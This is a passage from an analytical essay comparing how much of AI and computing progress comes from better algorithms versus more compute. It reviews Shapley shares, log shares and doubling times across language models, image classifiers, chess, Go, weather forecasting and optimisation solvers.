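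The number of interactions grows quickly with the number of factors. Algorithms, compute and data already have three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. Reporting the lowest and highest share across all orders takes only two numbers per factor. For algorithms in the earlier image-classifier example, those numbers would be 34% and 69%. This range would remain even if researchers knew every coefficient exactly, so it isn't a confidence interval.

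The algorithm-last and Shapley shares are uncertain because they depend on how well an LSTM would do with $10^{22}$ FLOP, and nobody has trained one at that scale. If the LSTM's exponent changes enough to widen or narrow the gap by 25%, with its loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP held fixed, the algorithm-last share ranges from 31% to 43% and the Shapley share from 22% to 28%. The algorithm-first share stays at 12%.

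## Whether the methods rank domains in the same order

Doubling times and Shapley shares can both rank domains, but a Shapley share also depends on how fast compute grew and how performance responds to it. A domain can therefore rank near the top by one measure and near the bottom by the other.

### Speed against share

Suppose that better technique doubles effective compute every $T_a$ months and that physical compute doubles every $T_c$ months. The log share of algorithms is then

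$$\frac{1/T_a}{1/T_a + 1/T_c} = \frac{T_c}{T_a + T_c}$$

For language models, $T_a$ is about 8.4 months, and Ho and colleagues take physical compute budgets to have doubled every 6 months ($T_c$), which gives an algorithmic log share of 42%. Linear programming had the same log share between about 2001 and 2020, with a $T_a$ of 72 months and a $T_c$ of 53 months. Algorithms improved more than eight times as fast in language modelling as in linear programming, but compute also grew more than eight times as fast, so the two fields tie on log share.

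Mixed-integer programming, where some of the quantities must be whole numbers, comes out ahead of language models by share. Its solvers became 50 times faster over the same two decades, a doubling time of 40 months and a share of 57%. (Compute means something different in these cases. The solver figures count only faster hardware, while AI budgets also grew because laboratories spent more.)

A domain's rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the period measured. According to a study that Ho and colleagues describe, better algorithms made one linear-programming solver more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. Its speed doubled about every 8 months, the same doubling time as for language models since 2012.

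If two domains have the same $T_c$, the one with the shorter $T_a$ has the larger log share, so both measures rank the domains in the same order. For Shapley shares to give that order too, the domains also need the same performance curve $h$ and the same total growth in compute. In the two-factor formula from the section on Shapley values, the algorithm share depends on the ratio of $h(a) - h(c)$ to $h(a+c) - h(0)$, where $a$ and $c$ are the logarithmic gains from algorithms and compute. If $h$ flattens as it rises, increasing $a$ raises the numerator at least as much as the denominator. The numerator is always smaller than the denominator, so the ratio rises, and so does the algorithm share.

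### A reversal caused by the metric

In a hypothetical example, total effective compute grows by ten orders of magnitude in both domain X and domain Y. Performance in X rises linearly with the number of orders of magnitude, $x$. Performance in Y follows $1 - e^{-x}$, which flattens towards a ceiling.

| | Domain X | Domain Y |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from algorithms | $10^6$ | $10^7$ |
| Growth in physical compute | $10^4$ | $10^3$ |
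| Doubling time, if this took ten years | 6.0 months | 5.2 months |
| Log share of algorithms | 60% | 70% |
| Shapley share of algorithms | 60% | 52% |

Y ranks above X on speed and log share but below X on Shapley share. In Y, the new algorithms alone would reach 99.9% of the ceiling, and the extra compute alone 95%. Algorithms therefore get almost all of the credit if they are added first and about 5% if they are added last. Y's Shapley share is the average of the two, which is close to one half.

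Y's curve is unusually steep. It is equivalent to a loss that falls with compute at an exponent of 0.43, while the image and language regressions gave exponents of 0.154 and about 0.025. With an exponent of 0.154, Y's Shapley share would be 63% and Y would stay ahead. The order reverses only above an exponent of about 0.21. Such a reversal is therefore a serious risk for test scores that approach 100%, and a smaller one for loss. The reversal also disappears if the researcher measures both domains by the logarithm of loss, because both curves are then straight lines.

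### Images and language models

Image classification and language modelling have estimates from all the main methods, but the regressions give little basis for ranking them. The estimated doubling times are 8.95 months for images (95% interval 3.55 to 25.4) and 8.4 months for language (4.5 to 14.3). If the errors are independent and roughly symmetric on a log scale, the chance that language progressed faster is about 54%, or about 71% with the corrected language estimate of 6.1 months.

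The two regressions also count compute differently. Erdil and Besiroglu count every pass over the training images, and when Ho and colleagues did the same for text, their median fell to 3.0 months. On that more comparable measure, progress in language is about three times as fast as in images, though the measure relies on papers reporting the number of passes accurately.

The fixed-threshold method doesn't establish whether algorithmic progress is faster for images or for language. For images, it gives a doubling time of 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's re-training and 7 to 8 months in Erdil and Besiroglu's data at accuracies of 60% to 80%. For language, it gives 6 to 15 months in the preprint and 12 to 17 months in the corrected version.

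The Shapley shares, by contrast, differ clearly between domains. The algorithm share ranges from 25% to 70% in images and from 5% to 40% in language, but these ranges cover different pairs of models and different lengths of time. A fairer comparison uses pairs about eight years apart, AlexNet and ViT-H/14 for images and the 2012 RNN and GPT-3 for language. The algorithm shares are then 43.7% for images and 18.9% for language.

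#### Where the 25-point gap comes from

Most of the difference between domains comes from compute growth. In the image equation, more compute and better use of compute act on the same term, so their shares of the gain are roughly proportional to their growth rates. From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, more compute accounted for 44.4% of the gain and better use of it for 38.3%. Better technique raised effective compute at a logarithmic rate of 1.03 a year, so physical compute must have grown at about $1.03 \times 44.4/38.3 \approx 1.20$ a year, or 3.3-fold. The same reasoning gave roughly 20-fold annual growth in the product of parameters and data between the RNN and GPT-3.

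| | AlexNet → VIT-H/14 | RNN → GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in effective compute from technique | 2.8× | 2.6× |
| Yearly growth in physical inputs | 3.3× | about 20× |
| Log share of algorithms | 46% | 24% |
| Shapley share of algorithms | 43.7% | 18.9% |

If the inputs of language models had also grown 3.3-fold a year, the log share of algorithms would have been about 44%, almost the same as for images. The 20-fold figure is probably too high because it leaves out repeated passes, so part of the gap between the two fields may come from how Ho and colleagues count data.

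The choice of metric hardly changes the shares. Switching from accuracy to log-odds changes the image share from 43.7% to 43.0%. For language, a rough recalculation using loss instead of perplexity again gives about 19%, with the preprint's constants and assuming the RNN is close to the smallest model in the sample.

How data is grouped doesn't explain the gap between images and language either. When data counts as scaling in both fields, the split is 44% algorithms and 56% scaling for images, and 19% algorithms and 81% scaling for language.

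#### The 22,000-fold and million-fold estimate

The 42% log share for language models comes from a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms and a million-fold growth in physical compute. It reflects typical budgets in the field rather than a pair of well-known models. If the doubling time were set to either end of its interval instead of the median, the log share would be 30% or 57%, so its range overlaps the upper part of the Shapley range.

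For the pairs in their Shapley table, Ho and colleagues report that compute grew by 9% a year between the Transformer and GPT-3 and 2% a year between the RNN and GPT-2. These can't be growth rates of compute itself, but they may be growth rates of its logarithm.

At the same six-month doubling of compute, the log share for images would be 40%. Language models therefore tie with image models when both have the average budget growth, but fall well behind when the comparison uses GPT-3. The ranking of the two fields by share depends on the compute growth used.

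### Five domains where compute "explains" progress

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, applied one method to five domains, which makes direct comparison easier:

- **Chess.** They collected programs from 1957 to 2019 and their Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. The ratings come from games against humans until 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. Compute is the number of positions a program examines per second.
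- **Go.** They converted the results of games against ranked human players into Elo, and used operations per second as compute. The compute data start in 1990.
- **Weather.** They compared the average error of American temperature forecasts three to seven days ahead with the capacity of the supercomputers at NOAA, the agency that makes them.
- **Protein folding.** Performance is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a predicted structure matches the measured one in CASP, a regular contest. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers and could extract compute for only five systems, including DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and 2.
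- **Oil exploration.** They compared BP's success rate in drilling exploratory offshore wells with the size of its supercomputers. They had planned to include three other companies, but two had too few data points and the third had implausible ones.

Their starting point is a production function with computing as a separate input:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha} K^{\beta}\,IT^{\gamma}$$

$Y$ is performance, $L$ labour, $K$ other capital, $IT$ computing power and $A$ a productivity multiplier. Labour and other capital changed little compared with computing power, so Thompson and colleagues leave them out, take logarithms, and regress performance on compute alone. The exponent $\gamma$ is between 0.02 and 0.11. Each additional unit of compute adds very little, and steady progress has required exponential growth in compute.

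The figures for how much compute "explains" come from a simpler regression, of performance $P$ itself on the logarithm of compute:

$$P = c_0 + c_1 \log_{10}(\text{compute}) + e$$

The share explained is $R^2$, which is one minus the variance of the errors $e$ divided by the variance of $P$.

| Domain | Observations | Effect of tenfold compute | Explained by compute ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | +242 Elo | 88% |
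| Go | 104 | +246 Elo | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | error falls by 0.30 to 0.36°F | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | +6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | +43 percentage points | 85% |

The 85% figure for oil isn't quite comparable with the others, because it is a share of what was left after Thompson and colleagues removed a separate trend. Drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites, by 14 percentage points a year at constant compute.

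#### Why $R^2$ is not a share of progress

The regression has no time trend. Suppose the true relationship is $P = \beta \log C + a t$, where $a$ is the yearly gain from better algorithms, and compute grows steadily so that $\log C = g t$. Then

$$P = \left(\beta + \frac{a}{g}\right) \log C$$

Because the points lie exactly on a line, $R^2$ is 100% whatever the values of $a$ and $\beta$, even if $\beta$ is zero and compute has no effect. $R^2$ measures how closely the points follow the line. The remainder, $1 - R^2$, is scatter, which can come from noisy ratings as easily as from algorithms.

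Thompson and colleagues describe their result, 49% to 94%, as the contribution of computing power together with the algorithm changes needed to use it. In an MIT News Q&A about the paper, Thompson said that users "must constantly redesign their algorithms" to take advantage of 10 or 100 times more compute. A compute-equivalent measure would count much of that redesign as algorithmic progress, so the range is closer to an upper limit on compute's contribution than to an estimate of it.

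They argue that the relationship is causal because engineers in these fields test the effect of compute directly. NOAA can run a forecast for twice as long as usual and check whether it improves before buying a faster machine. Such tests show that compute helps, but the split depends on how much it helps. The paper's appendix has one test with fixed software, the protein-folding project Rosetta@home. Ten times more compute raised its score by 0.003 to 0.008 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. The comparison across different systems gave 6.7 points. (The text describes the Rosetta@home gains as 3% to 8%, about ten times what the coefficients imply.) Rosetta@home may have reached a point where extra compute adds little, but the difference suggests that most of the 6.7 points came from newer methods that happened to use more compute.

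The order of the five domains also changes with the calculation. Thompson and colleagues repeated the regression using changes in performance and compute, to guard against a spurious correlation between two rising trends. The theory section of their paper implies another measure, which multiplies compute's effect by its growth and divides the result by the total growth in performance. The last column below gives this measure for the three domains with usable published figures.

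| Domain | $R^2$, levels | $R^2$, changes | Effect × growth, as a share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 94% | 37% | 95% |
| Chess | 88% | 3% | 90% |
| Protein folding | 87% | 95% | – |
| Oil exploration | 85% | 18% | – |
| Go | 49% | 24% | 85% |

Chess falls from second place to last when the regression uses changes, and its effect, 93 Elo for a tenfold increase in compute, is no longer statistically significant. Thompson and colleagues, however, write that the relationship is significant in every area. The chess figure may also be unreliable because it comes from 82 observations, while the main chess regression has 31, so the two can't use the same sample.

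Go's low $R^2$ seems to be mostly scatter. Compute for Go grew by 0.29 factors of ten a year. At 246 Elo per factor of ten, that accounts for 71 of the 84 Elo gained per year, or 85%. This estimate is rough because the rating trend starts in the 1970s and the compute trend in 1990. The last column gives little reason to think that algorithms mattered about four times as much in Go as in chess, as ranking the domains by the first column would imply.

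### Chess by several methods

Chess is a good domain for checking these figures because old programs still run and anyone can test them on new hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 analysis by Tom Adamczewski, who measured the improvement of chess engines at a fixed clock speed and found that hardware had been about twice as important as software. That implies shares of about 67% for hardware and 33% for software. Thompson and colleagues also found that compute mattered more, but their 88% leaves at most 12% for software.

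An engineering estimate in Thompson and colleagues' paper is closer to Adamczewski's result. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, expected 200 Elo from each tenfold increase in speed. Compute in chess grew by 0.14 factors of ten a year, so by this estimate it accounts for 28 of the 37.6 Elo gained per year, or 74%. The regression's estimate of 242 Elo per tenfold increase is higher, as expected if software improved while machines got faster.

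Measuring compute in positions per second adds another problem. Faster code raises this number without any new hardware, and a more careful evaluation of each position lowers it. The compute variable therefore includes part of the software progress.

Other estimates attribute more progress to software. AI Impacts calls the chess evidence very noisy but consistent with hardware causing about half of all progress, and gives the same figure for Go. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) concluded that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms accounted for 33% to 50% of the total. The two sets of estimates are probably not independent, since they cover several of the same domains and reach nearly the same figures. According to Hernandez and Brown, Grace took published estimates of the Elo gain from doubling hardware in chess and Go,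 and attributed any further gain to software. She also suggested treating her figures as optimistic, because researchers notice and measure the problems where progress is fast.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* used a more direct test, comparing the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, a leading free chess program. The old version needed about 32 times the compute to match the new one, while good desktop processors became about 8 times faster over the same period. Software's log share is therefore 5 of 8 doublings, or 63%, and software improvements doubled effective compute about every 19 months.

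| Basis of the estimate | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ of Elo on compute, 1957–2019 | 88% | 12% |
| Deep Blue team's return to speed, applied to the same trend | 74% | 26% |
| Adamczewski's fixed clock speed | 67% | 33% |
| AI Impacts' survey | about 50% | about 50% |
| Stockfish, 2013–2021 | 37% | 63% |

Some of this spread reflects real differences between periods. Stockfish gained a small neural network for evaluating positions in 2020, which caused a visible jump, and the Stockfish hardware row compares ordinary desktop computers rather than supercomputers. But the first three rows cover decades of progress and still range from 12% to 33% for software.

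The Elo scale also adds error. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts a rating gap of $\Delta E$ between versions of Stockfish into a compute-equivalent gain of $e^{\Delta E/143}$. Between the 2013 and 2021 versions, the gap is 631 Elo in Stockfish's own tests and 379 on a public list that compares many engines. The formula turns these gaps into gains of 83-fold and 14-fold, whereas the direct test found 32-fold. The 83-fold and 14-fold gains correspond to doubling times of 15 and 25 months.

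Chess also shows the scale-dependence described in the previous section. Paul Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) separates software that is better on any machine from software that is better only on big machines. He proposed comparing old and new engines at two levels of computing power. With the old engine's computing power, the comparison measures the absolute improvement on the task that the old engine's programmers had optimised for. With modern computing power, it also includes the benefit of adapting to the larger machine. These comparisons give the algorithm-first and algorithm-last shares, and he expected most published rates of software progress to lie between them.

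### The domains side by side

The next table lists the estimates by method. The last column shows the part of the variation that compute doesn't explain in Thompson and colleagues' regressions. This part is sometimes mistaken for an algorithm share.

| Domain | Doubling time, fixed level | Doubling time, regression | Log share of algorithms | Shapley share | Not explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
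| Language models | 6–17 months | 6–8 months | 24–42% | 5–41% | – |
| Image classification | 7–16 months | 9 months | 40–46% | 25–71% | – |
| Go | 4 months | – | about 50% | – | 51% |
| Chess | 15–25 months | – | 26–63% | – | 12% |
| Mixed-integer programming | 40 months | – | 57% | – | – |
| Linear programming | 72 months | – | 42% | – | – |
| Logical satisfiability | – | – | about 50% | – | – |
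| Weather | – | – | – | – | 6–27% |
| Oil exploration | – | – | – | – | 15% |
| Protein folding | – | – | – | – | 13% |

(The Go doubling time covers only the short period that Hernandez and Brown measured, so it doesn't belong to the same years as its share. The chess and Go log shares include estimates made in Elo, which rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.)

Five domains have both a doubling time and a log share for about the same period, and the two measures rank them differently. From fastest to slowest, the order is language models, images, chess, mixed-integer programming and linear programming. From largest to smallest log share, it is chess, mixed-integer programming, images, linear programming and language models, using the 63% Stockfish figure for chess and the matched pairs for images and language. With Adamczewski's 33% instead, chess drops to fourth,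 so the share ranking also depends on which chess estimate is used.

If physical compute had grown at the same rate in all five domains, the log shares of algorithms would rank the domains by how fast their algorithms improved. With compute doubling every 24 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law, the shares would be 74% for language models, 73% for images, 56% for chess, 37% for mixed-integer programming and 25% for linear programming. Language models rank last in the actual data because laboratories increased their training budgets so quickly, not because their algorithms improved slowly.
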